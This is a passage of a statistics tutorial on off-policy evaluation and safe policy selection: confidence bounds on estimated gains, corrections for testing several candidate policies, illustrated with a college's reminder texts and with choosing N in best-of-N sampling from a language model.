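Some policies make a chain of decisions about the same person, such as whether to send a text in each of the ten weeks before the deadline. The record of one person is then a *trajectory*, a sequence of situations, actions and outcomes. The log shows how a policy would have worked out for that person only if all the actions match. Thomas and colleagues therefore multiply the weights of the individual decisions:

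$$w=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\frac{\pi(a_t|x_t)}{p(a_t|x_t)}.$$

The product must cover every step because an early text can change both the outcome and the later situations. To estimate a gain, the analyst computes this product for the candidate and the baseline, then subtracts the baseline's value from the candidate's.

If the college tosses a fresh coin each week and a candidate prescribes a fixed schedule, each extra week halves the number of matching students and doubles their weight. With 4,000 students and a 40% filing rate, the standard error of the gain over the coin toss grows like this:

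| Weekly decisions | Students who match throughout | Weight of each | Standard error, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,000 | 2 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 500 | 8 | 2.6 |
| 5 | 125 | 32 | 5.6 |
| 10 | about 4 | 1,024 | 32 |

At ten weeks the log is useless for estimating a candidate's gain, even though every decision was a fair coin toss. Jiang and Li (2016), in *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, note that the variance of the estimate easily grows exponentially with the number of steps.

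If outcomes arrive along the way, the analyst can avoid part of the problem by weighting each one only by the decisions made up to that point, since later decisions can't have affected it. This doesn't help the college, whose only outcome comes at the end. Jiang and Li also extend the doubly robust estimate to trajectories by predicting, at each step, the outcome still to come. But they prove that, without extra knowledge of how one situation leads to the next, no unbiased method can remove the noise that comes from chance events between the decisions. Their estimate reaches this limit when the prediction model is perfect.

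Jiang and Li tried both estimates as safety tests in a standard simulated task, in which a program must drive an underpowered car up a hill in at most 100 steps. The doubly robust test improved the policy far more, mainly because the weighted test could not accept a policy that differed much from the logging policy. To check whether the doubly robust test was just less strict, they then supplied candidates built to perform badly. With 5,000 recorded runs, it was at least as safe as the weighted test.

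### Four ways to a lower bound

A lower confidence bound is the estimated gain minus a margin. The methods below compute this margin differently, but all assume that the rows are independent. Here n is the number of rows, s is the standard deviation of the contributions, and b is their range, the difference between the largest and smallest possible contributions.

*Hoeffding's inequality* gives the margin

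$$b\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{2n}}.$$

This test requires only that the analyst know the range of the contributions beforehand. The error rate is then at most α for any number of rows and any distribution within that range. However, the margin has to be wide enough for the worst case, in which half of the contributions lie at each end of the range.

The *empirical Bernstein* bound also holds for any number of rows but uses the spread that the analyst actually sees. Maurer and Pontil (2009), in *Empirical Bernstein Bounds and Sample Variance Penalization*, prove a version for quantities between 0 and 1. Scaled to a range of b, the margin is

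$$s\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2/\alpha)}{n}}+\frac{7\,b\,\ln(2/\alpha)}{3(n-1)}.$$

The first term depends on the observed spread. The second allows for the observed spread being too low by chance. The second term still depends on the range, but it shrinks as 1/n rather than 1/√n, so it matters less in a large log.

The *normal approximation* is the bound from the first example, with the margin

$$z_{1-\alpha}\,\frac{s}{\sqrt n},$$

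where z is 1.645 for α = 0.05. The t-test replaces z with a slightly larger number, 1.73 for 20 rows and 1.646 for 2,000, because s is only an estimate. Both assume that the error of the average follows a normal curve. For contributions with a finite variance that becomes true as the log grows, but no theorem tells the analyst that a particular log is large enough.

The normal approximation can fail when a candidate barely differs from the baseline. *Off-Policy Confidence Interval Estimation with Confounded Markov Decision Process* (2022) requires that two policies are not too close before it applies a normal interval to their difference. Suppose a candidate changes the decision for a handful of students, and the only three who filed had all been texted. The normal approximation gives a p-value of 0.04, so the candidate passes. But if texts have no effect and a coin toss decided who got one,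 the probability that all three filers had been texted is 0.125.

The *bootstrap* replaces the normal curve with resampling. The analyst draws n rows at random from the log, allowing repeats, recomputes the gain, and repeats this 2,000 times. The 100th smallest result is the 95% lower bound. Hanna, Stone and Niekum (2016) describe this version in *Bootstrapping with Models*, and Thomas and colleagues use a refinement called BCa that adjusts for skew. The method assumes that the log resembles the population it came from. Hanna and colleagues point out that it has no guarantee for a finite log, so the error rate only approximates the chosen level and can exceed it.

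To compare the margins, take a log of 10,000 cases in which a coin toss decided who got a treatment. 10% of the cases had a good outcome. The baseline treats nobody and the candidate treats everybody, so they differ on every case. Each good outcome contributes +2 or −2, so the range is 4 and the standard deviation is 0.63. The last column repeats the calculation for a log in which only 5% of cases got the treatment.

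| Method, α = 0.05 | Margin in points, one in two treated | Margin in points, one in twenty treated |
|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | 4.9 | 26 |
| Empirical Bernstein | 2.1 | 5.8 |
| Normal approximation | 1.0 | 2.4 |
| Bootstrap | about 1.0 | about 2.4 |

With the coin-toss log and the normal approximation, the candidate passes if it seems to raise the rate of good outcomes from 10% to a little over 11%. With Hoeffding's inequality, the rate would have to reach almost 15%, and the organisation would need about 221,000 cases instead of 10,000 to shrink the margin to that of the normal approximation. Most of the difference arises because Hoeffding's inequality allows for a worst-case standard deviation of 2, while the actual one is 0.63. This gap is largest when outcomes are rare, as they often are in practice.

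### How often the bounds are wrong

Thomas and colleagues ran a simulation to compare actual error rates. They drew between 20 and 2,000 values from a gamma distribution, which has a long upper tail like that of weighted outcomes, and computed a 95% lower bound on its mean. They repeated this 100,000 times. A bound that uses its full error level should exceed the true mean in 5% of trials.

The guaranteed bound made no errors in any trial. It was related to the empirical Bernstein bound but cut off very large values, because a gamma distribution has no upper limit. The t-test's error rate started below 5% and approached it as the samples grew, while the BCa bootstrap's error rate stayed near 5% throughout.

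The t-test is conservative on small samples because the data are skewed toward rare large values. Most small samples contain too few of these values, so their average and lower bound are too low. A sample with too many of them has a high average, but its large spread brings the lower bound back down.

This is reassuring only for quantities with a long *upper* tail, such as the value of a policy when outcomes can't be negative. A gain can also have a long lower tail. Suppose a log has 1,000 cases and the logging policy took some action 1% of the time. The baseline always takes that action, the candidate never does, and 10% of cases turn out well whichever action is taken, so the true gain is zero. Each good outcome after the rare action contributes −100. A log contains one such outcome on average, but 37% of logs contain none. In those logs the baseline appears never to succeed, and the candidate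 passes with an apparent gain of ten percentage points. The bootstrap fails in the same way, because resampling can't produce a record that isn't in the log.

The problem doesn't arise when the baseline is the policy that produced the log, as it is for the college. The weight is then π(a|x)/p(a|x) − 1, which is never below −1, so any long tail is on the harmless side. An organisation whose log comes from another policy should check its largest negative contributions before relying on a normal or bootstrap bound.

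A low *effective sample size* is a useful warning sign. *Confident Off-Policy Evaluation and Selection through Self-Normalized Importance Weighting* (Kuzborskij, Vernade and colleagues, 2021) describes it as the number of records from the new policy itself that would be as informative as the weighted log. It equals the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. If 200 of 4,000 students match a policy and each has a weight of 20, the effective sample size is 200. If one weight is far larger than the rest combined, the effective sample size is close to one, however long the log is.

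One way to handle very large weights is to drop the rows that have them, as the Bing team did. When outcomes can't be negative, dropping rows can only lower a policy's estimated value, so a lower bound on that value remains valid. But dropping large negative contributions to a gain makes the candidate look better than it is. Kuzborskij and colleagues instead divide by the sum of the weights, which limits the influence of any one row, and derive a guaranteed bound for the result. The bound covers the value of one policy, and they prove it only for problems in which exactly one action per case succeeds.

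Most applied work uses approximate bounds. *Counterfactual Estimation and Optimization of Click Metrics for Search Engines* (2014) uses normal intervals because the guaranteed ones describe the worst case, and Jiang and Li find strict intervals usually too pessimistic. In the comparison by Cho and colleagues, a test with a finite-sample guarantee passed none of the candidate cutoffs, although at least half of them truly beat the baseline. Dudík and colleagues defend guaranteed bounds for internet-scale logs, which can be large enough that the extra width hardly matters. A newer option is *empirical likelihood*, which finds the range of values that fit the data well without assuming a particular distribution. *Bayesian Inference of Contextual Bandit Policies via Empirical Likelihood* (2026) uses it to analyse several policies jointly in small logs.

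For a log with thousands of records, moderate weights and a baseline that is also the logging policy, the normal approximation is a sensible default. If a wrong decision would do serious harm and the log is huge, a guaranteed bound avoids one assumption with little downside.

### The college's five candidates

Candidates A to D each guarantee an ordinary text to one group. Candidate E guarantees 1,950 students with lower grades a text that also offers a call with an adviser. Last spring's log includes such texts because a second coin toss decided whether a text was a plain reminder or also made this offer, so a quarter of all students got the offer.

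A filer in E's group contributes (1 − ¼) / ¼ = +3 if they got the offer and −1 if they did not. With 215 filers who got the offer and 565 who did not, the contributions add up to 3 × 215 − 565 = 80. Dividing by 4,000 gives a gain of 2.00 points. The standard error is √(9 × 215 + 565) / 4,000 = 50 / 4,000, or 1.25 points.

| Candidate | Group with a guaranteed text | Filers who match / don't match | Gain, in points | Standard error | One-sided p-value | 95% lower bound |
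|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 160 with an unfinished form | 42 / 22 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.006 | 0.17 |
| B | 640 renewing for the first time | 146 / 110 | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.0122 | 0.24 |
| C | 2,560 studying part-time | 542 / 482 | 1.50 | 0.80 | 0.030 | 0.18 |
| D | 250 who transferred from elsewhere | 56 / 44 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.115 | −0.11 |
| E | 1,950 with lower grades (adviser offer) | 215 / 565 | 2.00 | 1.25 | 0.055 | −0.06 |

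The p-values and bounds use the normal approximation.

The candidates rank quite differently by estimated gain than by p-value. E has clearly the largest estimated gain but narrowly fails at the 5% level. A has the second-smallest estimated gain but the smallest p-value, because it leaves 96% of students to the coin toss and so its estimate has little noise. E's estimate is noisier because E changes the decision for almost half of the students and depends on an action that appears less often in the log.

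None of the five candidates would pass with either guaranteed bound. Hoeffding's margin is 3.9 points for A to D and twice that for E. The empirical Bernstein margin for A is 0.97 points, nearly double A's estimated gain.

With the normal approximation, A, B and C would each pass if it were the college's only candidate. *Statistical Inference in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, notes that nearly all such intervals assume a policy known in advance. The college fixed its candidates in advance, but there are five of them, so it can't adopt A, B or C until it corrects for testing all five.

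## Correct for the number of candidates and choose among those that pass

Comparing several candidates with one baseline is an old statistical problem. Dunnett (1955), in *A Multiple Comparison Procedure for Comparing Several Treatments with a Control*, considered experiments such as field trials that compare treated plots with a few untreated ones. In finance, the candidates are trading strategies and the baseline is a benchmark. White (2000), in *A Reality Check for Data Snooping*, wrote that researchers can hardly avoid reusing such data, because they usually have only one history. Sullivan, Timmermann and White (1998), in *Data snooping, technical trading, rule performance, and the bootstrap*, applied White's method to 100 years of daily Dow Jones data. They expanded an earlier study's set of 26 trading rules so that the correction would cover every rule from which the winner could have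 been chosen. Romano and Wolf (2005), in *Stepwise Multiple Testing as Formalized Data Snooping*, developed a stepwise method that compares strategies with a benchmark and controls the family-wise error rate in large samples.

The college also has one history, several candidates and one baseline. It can use any of four standard procedures to turn its five results into a *certified set*, which contains the candidates that still pass after correcting for the number tested.

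### Bonferroni: divide the error level equally

The simplest correction takes two steps.

1. Divide the error level by the number of candidates.
2. Pass every candidate whose p-value is at or below the result.

With five candidates and α = 5%, the limit is 1%, so each unsafe candidate passes with probability at most 1%. The probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities. If $K_0$ of the K candidates are unsafe, then

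$$\text{FWER} \le K_0 \times \frac{\alpha}{K} \le \alpha.$$

The college doesn't need to know $K_0$, because $K_0$ can't be larger than $K$. It also doesn't need to know how the tests depend on each other, because the sum is an upper limit whether false passes tend to happen in the same logs or in different ones. *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection From Tuning to Guarantees* (Farzaneh and Simeone, 2026) gives the same proof and describes the method as a simple baseline with minimal assumptions that becomes conservative when $K$ is large.

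Only A passes, with a p-value of 0.006. B narrowly fails at 0.0122. The college can also multiply each p-value by five and compare the result with 5%, which gives 0.031 for A and 0.061 for B. It would adopt A, with an estimated gain of 20 filings, and pass up the larger estimated gains of B (36), C (60) and E (80).

If the tests are independent, the limit can rise to $1-(1-\alpha)^{1/K}$, the *Šidák* correction. For five candidates, the limit is then 1.02% instead of 1%, and B still fails. The improvement is so small that it rarely justifies assuming independence.

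### Holm: relax the limit after each pass

Holm's procedure, from 1979, starts with the same limit and raises it each time a candidate passes.

1. Sort the candidates by p-value, smallest first.
2. Compare the first p-value with α/K, the second with α/(K − 1), the third with α/(K − 2), and so on.
3. Stop at the first failure. Every candidate before it passes.

| Candidate | p-value | Limit | Result |
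|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.006 | 0.05 / 5 = 0.0100 | Passes |
| B | 0.0122 | 0.05 / 4 = 0.0125 | Passes |
| C | 0.030 | 0.05 / 3 = 0.0167 | Fails |
| E | 0.055 | – | Not tested |
| D | 0.115 | – | Not tested |

The error rate stays at or below α because of what must be true when the first unsafe candidate passes. Only safe candidates have passed before it, so all $K_0$ unsafe candidates are still waiting when its turn comes, and the limit is at most $\alpha/K_0$. A false pass therefore requires at least one of the $K_0$ unsafe candidates to have a p-value at or below $\alpha/K_0$, which happens with probability at most $K_0 \times \alpha/K_0 = \alpha$. This argument uses the same sum as Bonferroni's, so the college again doesn't need to know how the tests depend on each other.

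B passes partly because A did. If A's p-value had been 0.02, B would have had the smallest p-value and failed against the 1% limit. Relaxing the limit to α/4 after A passes still controls the family-wise error rate. If A is safe, at most four unsafe candidates remain, so α/4 is strict enough. If A is unsafe, A's pass is already a false one, and further passes can't raise the probability of having at least one false pass.

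*Family-wise Error Rate Control with E-values* (Hartog and Lei, 2026) derives Holm's procedure from the more general *closure principle*. For every possible group of candidates, the analyst tests the claim that no candidate in the group beats the baseline. A candidate passes only if the analyst rejects this claim for every group that contains it. One group consists of exactly the candidates that are no better than the baseline. Any false pass requires wrongly rejecting the claim for that group, which happens with probability at most α.

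Five candidates form 31 groups. Testing each group with Bonferroni's method gives the same result as Holm's. B passes because even in its hardest group, which is B, C, D and E, the smallest p-value is 0.0122, just below the limit of 0.05 / 4. C fails because the smallest p-value in the group C, D and E is 0.030, above the limit of 0.0167. Hartog and Lei cite a 1988 proof that every procedure that controls the family-wise error rate and can't be improved upon is a closed test of this kind.

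Holm's procedure passes every candidate that Bonferroni's passes, sometimes more, and makes no extra assumptions. Bonferroni's still has the advantage of directly providing simultaneous lower bounds on the gains. *Hochberg's* procedure uses Holm's limits but starts from the largest p-value and stops at the first one within its limit. It can pass more candidates than Holm's, but Farzaneh and Simeone note that it needs the tests to be independent or positively dependent in a specific sense. For the college, it also passes A and B.

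### A joint critical value from the correlations

Bonferroni's and Holm's methods allow for the worst case, in which each unsafe candidate passes by chance in a different log. But candidates that affect many of the same students tend to pass by chance in the same logs. The *max-t* procedure, also called sup-t, accounts for this.

1. Divide each estimated gain by its standard error.
2. Find the number c that the largest of the K ratios would exceed in only 5% of logs if all the true gains were zero. This is the *joint critical value*.
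3. Pass every candidate whose ratio is above c.

An unsafe candidate has a true gain below zero, so its ratio can exceed c only if its estimate is more than c standard errors too high. By the choice of c, the probability that *any* of the K estimates is that far off is 5%. This holds whatever the true gains are, so the control is strong. It also means that the bounds

$$\text{estimated gain} - c \times \text{standard error}$$

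lie below all K true gains at once in 95% of logs.

To find c, the analyst must know how the estimates correlate. In an experiment with equally large groups, equal noise and one shared control group, Dunnett's setting, each pair of estimated gains has a correlation of 0.5, because the noise in the control group affects both. The critical value then solves

$$\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} \Phi\big(\sqrt{2}\,c+u\big)^{K}\,\phi(u)\,du = 1-\alpha,$$

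where Φ and φ are the normal probability and the height of the normal curve, as before. For five candidates and α = 5%, c is about 2.23. Bonferroni's equivalent is 2.33, and a single test needs 1.645.

| Candidate | Gain / standard error | Simultaneous lower bound, in points |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2.50 | 0.05 |
| B | 2.25 | 0.01 |
| C | 1.88 | −0.28 |
| D | 1.20 | −0.26 |
| E | 1.60 | −0.79 |

With these correlations B passes, though only just.

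The college's real correlations depend on how many filers the groups share. For candidates A to D, the correlation between two candidates is the number of filers their groups share, divided by the square root of the product of the group sizes. A's group has 64 filers and C's has 1,024, so even if all of A's filers are also in C's group, the correlation is 64 / 256 = 0.25, and not every pair can reach 0.5. If all the correlations were zero, c would be 2.32 and B would fail.

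In a stepwise version, the analyst computes a new critical value for the four remaining candidates after A passes, just as Holm's procedure moves from α/5 to α/4. If no correlation is negative, this value is at most about 2.23, so B passes however much the groups overlap. If the correlations are 0.5, C then needs a ratio of at least 2.06, and it fails.

The analyst usually estimates the correlations by resampling the log. *The Romano-Wolf Multiple Hypothesis Correction in Stata* (Clarke, Romano and Wolf) describes a ready-made command for this and calls the method considerably more powerful than Bonferroni's or Holm's. Its guarantee is weaker, though, and holds only approximately in a finite log.

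Romano and Wolf also recommend dividing each estimate by its standard error where possible, which matters a lot for the college. If the college instead compared the raw gains with a common margin, E's noisy estimate, with its standard error of 1.25 points, would make that margin at least 1.645 × 1.25, or 2.06 points. This is more than any of the five estimated gains, so no candidate could pass, not even A, whose estimate is precise.

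### Fixed-sequence testing: test in a preset order

The college doesn't have to divide the error level at all if it decides on an order before looking at the outcomes.

1. Put the candidates in order, most promising first.
2. Test the first one at the full 5%. If it passes, test the next one at the full 5%, and so on.
3. Stop at the first failure. Every candidate before it passes.

The proof uses the first unsafe candidate in the order. Any other unsafe candidate comes later, so it can pass only if this one has passed. A false pass therefore requires this candidate to pass its own test at the 5% level. The probability of any false pass is then at most 5%, however the tests depend on each other.

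The result depends heavily on the order.

| Order | Tests | Certified set |
|---|---|---|
| Largest group first: C, E, B, D, A | C passes, E fails | C |
| Smallest group first: A, D, B, E, C | A passes, D fails | A |
| Adviser offer first: E, C, B, A, D | E fails | Empty |

With the first order, the college adopts C, with an estimated gain of 1.5 points. None of the other three procedures passes C. With the last order, it keeps the coin toss, even though A, B and C would each have passed at the 5% level. A candidate with a noisy estimate, such as E, is a risky choice for first place, though the staff could reasonably put E there. They might well expect an adviser's call to help more than a plain reminder, and E has the highest estimated gain.

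A poor order makes the procedure less likely to find a better policy, but the guarantee still holds as long as the order isn't based on the results being tested. If the college sorted its candidates by p-value, it would pass every one at or below 5%, just as it would without a correction. It should base the order on costs, staff judgement or other data, such as a part of the log set aside for this purpose.

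### Five answers from the same log

The table shows which policy the college would adopt under each procedure if it always took the highest estimate among the candidates that pass.

| Procedure | Controls the FWER | Needs the dependence between tests | Passes | Adopted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest estimate, no test | No | – | – | E |
| Uncorrected tests at 5% | No | – | A, B, C | C |
| Bonferroni | Yes | No | A | A |
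| Holm | Yes | No | A, B | B |
| Max-t, all correlations 0.5 | Yes, in large logs | Yes | A, B | B |
| Fixed sequence, largest group first | Yes | No | C | C |
| Fixed sequence, adviser offer first | Yes | No | None | Coin toss |

(The yes for Bonferroni, Holm and fixed sequence assumes valid p-values. The college's own p-values use the normal approximation, so they are only approximately valid.)

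Someone who sees this table before choosing a procedure can get almost any result, so the procedure belongs on the list of things to fix before testing. Holm's procedure is a good default for an organisation with no strong view about the order. Max-t is better when the log is large and the candidates overlap a lot, as neighbouring cutoffs on one score do.

The college can't adjust α after seeing the results either. Holm's procedure would pass C at an error level of 9.1%, so a college that sees this might decide to accept 10%. To measure the harm this can do, Hartog and Lei count each false pass as one divided by the error level used, so a false pass at a stricter level counts for more. If the level is fixed in advance, the average count is at most one. If the user instead picks the lowest level at which Holm's procedure passes anything, the average is infinite in their example.

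They propose a version based on *e-values*, measures of evidence whose average is at most one when the candidate is no better than the baseline. This version lets the user choose the level after seeing the data and still keeps the average count at most one. They add that for a sample of fixed size, e-values can have much less power than the best p-values. A college that can settle on 5% beforehand has little reason to accept that loss of power.

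### Learn then Test: one recipe for all of them

Angelopoulos and colleagues combine these methods into a general recipe called Learn then Test, which carries over directly from prediction models to policies.

1. List the candidates. For each one, state the null hypothesis that it fails the requirement, here that its gain is zero or less.
2. Compute a valid p-value for each null hypothesis from data that played no part in building the candidates.
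3. Apply any procedure that controls the family-wise error rate. The candidates that pass form the certified set.
4. Choose any candidate in the certified set, or none if the set is empty.

The analyst can change one step without affecting the others. A guaranteed p-value in step 2 together with Holm's procedure in step 3 gives a guarantee for any number of records, while a p-value from the normal approximation makes the same guarantee approximate. (In their notation, δ is the error level and α is the largest acceptable risk.)

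One of their examples is a program that labels the objects in a photograph by scoring each possible label and reporting those above a threshold. They wanted at most 20% of the reported labels to be wrong on average, with an error level of 10%, and they had 4,000 photographs on which to test 1,001 thresholds. Bonferroni's limit would be about 0.01% for each threshold. But a higher threshold nearly always means fewer wrong labels, so they could start at the highest threshold and work down, testing each one at the full 10%.

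Sometimes the candidates have a natural order but no obvious starting point. An analyst comparing a hundred cutoffs on a grade average may expect neighbouring cutoffs to do about equally well but not know which ones are good. The analyst can then start from several points and divide α among them. With an α of 5% and five starting points, each test uses a limit of 1%, compared with 0.05% under Bonferroni's method. Angelopoulos and colleagues report large gains in power over Bonferroni's method with both one and several starting points.

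They also use *graphical testing*, a more flexible scheme from Bretz and colleagues. Each candidate starts with a share of α, and the analyst decides in advance how to redistribute that share if the candidate passes. Holm's procedure is the case where all candidates start with equal shares and the share of each one that passes is split equally among those remaining. When A passes, its 1% is split among the other four, which raises their limits from 1% to 1.25%.

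Suppose the college had instead given 2.5% each to A and C, with A's share going to C if A passed, C's to B, and B's to E. A passes at 2.5%, which raises C's limit to 5%. C passes with a p-value of 0.030, and B then passes at 5% too. E fails with a p-value of 0.055, so the college certifies A, B and C. If A had failed, the college could still have tested C at 2.5% and continued if C passed. A fixed sequence starting with A would have ended when A failed. But like a fixed sequence, this plan works well only if the college guesses in advance which candidates are promising.

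### Choose from the certified set or keep the baseline

Suppose the college used Holm's procedure, so A and B are certified. The simplest choice is B, which has the higher estimated gain. The college might still prefer A if texts are expensive. A guarantees a text to 160 students, about half of whom would have got one anyway, so it needs about 80 extra texts for an estimated 20 extra filings, while B needs about 320 extra texts for an estimated 36. The donor would pay for four texts per extra filing with A and about nine with B. The 5% limit holds for either choice. Some organisations instead choose the candidate with the highest lower bound, which favours precisely estimated gains.

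The college should be modest when it announces the expected benefit. B's estimated gain is 0.90 points, but with correlations of 0.5 its simultaneous lower bound is only 0.008 points, less than one extra filing among 4,000 students. The test supports the claim that B is better than the coin toss but provides little evidence of how much better.

The guarantee also doesn't cover combinations of policies that passed, such as guaranteeing texts to both A's group and B's group. If the two groups don't overlap, the gains add up and the combined policy is safe whenever A and B are. If they overlap, the texts might help only the students who are in both groups and put off the others. A and B could then each be better than the coin toss while the combination is worse. To adopt the combination, the college would have had to include it as a sixth candidate.

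If the certified set is empty, the college keeps its coin toss. Some applications have no such safe fallback. Haroon and Fleming (2026, *Certified Safety Curation*) used Learn then Test to select recorded runs for training a simulated robot. They ranked the runs by a safety score and tested cutoffs on that score, starting with the strictest. Using checks of 200 runs, they aimed for 90% confidence that at most 25% of the selected runs were unsafe.

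Haroon and Fleming obtained a certified selection on four of 15 tasks. On the other 11, their method fell back on a cautious selection labelled as uncertified, which might contain too many unsafe runs. Even when a selection is certified, the guarantee covers only the training data. They measured how safely the trained robots behaved but did not put a bound on it.

### An application: how many answers to sample from a language model

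*Best-of-N sampling* is a way to improve a language model's output without retraining it. The model writes N answers to the same prompt, a second model scores them, and the user gets the answer with the highest score. A larger N can help, but it can also do harm, because the scoring model sometimes gives high scores to wrong answers, and a larger N produces more of these. *Efficient Best-of-N Policy Evaluation for Inference-Time Alignment* (Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) presents a method for choosing N from logged data. The baseline is N = 1, which is ordinary use of the model, and the candidates in the paper's experiments are the eight powers of two from 2 to 256.

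The log contains one ordinary answer per prompt and a record of how good it was. To reweight these outcomes, the analyst would normally need the probability of each answer, which many commercial models don't reveal. Schweisthal and colleagues get around this with ranks. Suppose a logged answer scores higher than a share F of the model's possible answers to the same prompt. It would win a best-of-N contest if the N − 1 other answers all scored lower, which has probability $F^{N-1}$. Since the answer could be any of the N entries, its weight is about

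$$N F^{N-1}.$$

The analyst can estimate F by sampling more answers and scoring them, without checking whether the answers are correct. At N = 2, an answer that beats 99% of the others gets a weight of about 2. At N = 256, its weight is about 20, while an answer that beats only 90% gets a weight near zero. In the paper's data, the effective sample size fell from 3,973 prompts at N = 1 to about 25 at N = 256.

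The max-t procedure corrects for the eight candidates. It computes each prompt's contribution to the estimated gain for each N and subtracts the average. It then multiplies each prompt's contributions by a random number drawn from a normal distribution, using the same number for all eight values of N to preserve the correlations. From these products it computes one standardised sum for each N and records the largest. After 2,000 repetitions, the joint critical value is the value that only 5% of these maxima exceed. The method selects the N with the highest simultaneous lower bound, or N = 1 if no bound is above zero. The paper proves that the probability of choosing an N worse than the baseline is at most α as the log grows.

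They tested this on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, with three small language models (Qwen3.5-4B, Llama-3.2-3B and Gemma-2-2B) and two scoring models (OASST and Skywork). For each combination, they built 100 logs by redrawing which answer counted as the logged one, and measured the accuracy of the chosen N on 1,319 separate problems. The table shows the average change in accuracy from N = 1, in percentage points. The percentage in brackets is the *harm rate*, the share of logs that led to a choice worse than N = 1. Entries without brackets had a harm rate of zero.

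| Language model, scoring model | Always N = 256 | Doubly robust, highest estimate | Doubly robust, lower bounds | Weighting only, highest estimate | Weighting only, lower bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, OASST | −1.50 (100%) | −0.82 (73%) | −0.19 (14%) | −0.84 (77%) | 0.00 (1%) |
| Llama, OASST | −0.51 (100%) | −0.09 (53%) | −0.05 (12%) | −0.03 (44%) | 0.01 |
| Gemma, OASST | 4.23 | 4.51 | 3.98 | 4.45 | 3.25 |
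| Qwen, Skywork | 3.11 | 2.91 | 2.23 | 2.57 | 0.38 |
| Llama, Skywork | 15.92 | 15.07 | 14.12 | 13.95 | 8.86 |
| Gemma, Skywork | 23.71 | 22.91 | 20.57 | 21.86 | 16.17 |

The first row is the hardest case because N = 1 is already the best choice and any change does harm. An analyst who picks the highest estimate makes things worse in about three quarters of the logs. The simultaneous lower bounds cut this share to 14% with the doubly robust estimate and 1% with weighting only.

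The 14% is still well above the 5% error level. With 100 logs, its standard error is about 3.5 points, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap. Schweisthal and colleagues attribute the excess to intervals that are too narrow at the largest values of N. For this pair of models, the doubly robust 95% interval at N = 256 contained the true value only 85% of the time. When they added N = 512 to the candidates, the harm rate rose to 33%. A joint critical value corrects for the number of candidates, but it relies on accurate standard errors, and an effective sample of 25 prompts is too small to provide them.

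Weighting alone did less harm partly because its estimates were so noisy. At N = 256 its intervals were 1.7 to 5.5 times as wide as the doubly robust ones, so few candidates passed. It therefore missed much of the gain where a larger N helped. With Qwen and the Skywork scorer, N = 256 would have raised accuracy by 3.11 points, but choosing by the lower bounds from weighting alone raised it by only 0.38, compared with 2.23 for the doubly robust bounds.

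The direct method, which relies only on a model's predictions, chose a harmful N in all 100 logs with Qwen and the OASST scorer, even with simultaneous lower bounds. Its estimates had very little noise but a systematic error, which correcting for the number of candidates does not reduce.

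## Find out how conservative the result is and where the caution comes from

A procedure that almost never adopts a bad policy may also rarely adopt a good one. In the best-of-N experiments, the lower bounds from weighting alone almost never led to harm, but for one pair of models they missed most of the available gain. People call such a procedure "conservative", a word that can mean two different things.

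A *test* is conservative if its error rate is lower than the user accepted, for instance 0.1% of logs instead of 5%. A *selection rule* is conservative if it keeps the baseline, or stays near it, when better candidates exist. A conservative test makes the selection rule more conservative because its wide margin stops good policies as well as bad ones. But a rule can be conservative even if its test errs at exactly the allowed rate. For example, a list that truly gains one point fails a single test with an error rate of exactly 5% in 74% of the college's possible logs.

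### The chance that a better policy passes

A candidate passes when its estimated gain exceeds the margin. The estimate varies around the true gain by about one standard error, so the chance of passing is Φ((gain − margin) / SE), where Φ is the normal probability as before. With the normal approximation and Bonferroni's correction, the margin is $z_{1-\alpha/K}$ standard errors, which gives

$$\text{power}=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\text{gain}}{\text{SE}}-z_{1-\alpha/K}\right).$$

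Suppose one of the college's five original lists truly gains two points, or 80 extra filings, with a standard error of one point, and the correlations between the lists are all 0.5. The table shows how often that list would pass under rules of decreasing strictness, and how often at least one list would pass if all of them were useless.

| Rule | Margin, in points | Error rate if no list is better | Chance that the two-point list passes |
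|---|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding, corrected for five | 4.80 | under 0.001% | 0.3% |
| Empirical Bernstein, corrected for five | 3.87 | under 0.03% | 3% |
| Normal approximation, Bonferroni for five | 2.33 | 4.0% | 37% |
| Normal approximation, max-t for five | 2.23 | 5.0% | 41% |
| Normal approximation, one candidate only | 1.64 | 5.0% | 64% |
| One candidate, adopted if its estimate is above zero | 0 | 50% | 98% |

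For this college, the choice of bound matters more than the number of candidates. Replacing Hoeffding's inequality with the normal approximation raises the chance of passing from 0.3% to 37%. Keeping Hoeffding's inequality and testing only one list would raise it to 3%.

The power formula is for planning, so it should use a gain that the college would be sorry to miss. The estimated gain of the best-looking candidate is a poor substitute because selection has inflated it. In *CSPI-MT*, Cho and colleagues use the single-candidate formula to predict, from a fifth of the log, whether a cutoff will pass the test on the rest. They warn that predictions from so little data are too optimistic.

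### Bounds built for the worst possible data

Hoeffding's inequality allows for a worst case in which the college's estimates have a standard error of 1.58 points. The actual standard error is 1.0, because the 60% of students who didn't file contribute zero.

That explains only part of the excess. Even in the worst case, the normal approximation would need a margin of 3.7 points, while Hoeffding's inequality gives 4.8. Hoeffding's margin is always large enough, so it is usually larger than necessary. The college would need about 17,000 students instead of 4,000 to shrink Hoeffding's margin to 2.33 points.

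The empirical Bernstein bound multiplies the standard error by 3.26, compared with 2.33 for the normal approximation, and then adds 0.6 points. Using it would make the college's result much more conservative than it probably needs to be, since the normal approximation suits a log like its own.

### Overlap between similar candidates

The more the candidates tend to pass by chance in the same logs, the further the actual family-wise error rate under Bonferroni's correction falls below α, because the correction ignores this overlap. The table gives this rate at α = 5% when every true gain is zero.

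| Correlation between the estimates | 5 candidates | 100 candidates |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.9% | 4.9% |
| 0.5 | 4.0% | 2.5% |
| 0.9 | 2.2% | 0.5% |
| 1 | 1.0% | 0.05% |

*Early and Late Buzzards*, a paper on testing methods for wildlife data, says that Bonferroni's method is conservative when there are many hypotheses or when they are highly correlated. The table suggests that the number matters mainly when the candidates overlap, as a hundred cutoffs on one grade average do. With independent estimates, a hundred candidates leave almost as little unused error as five.

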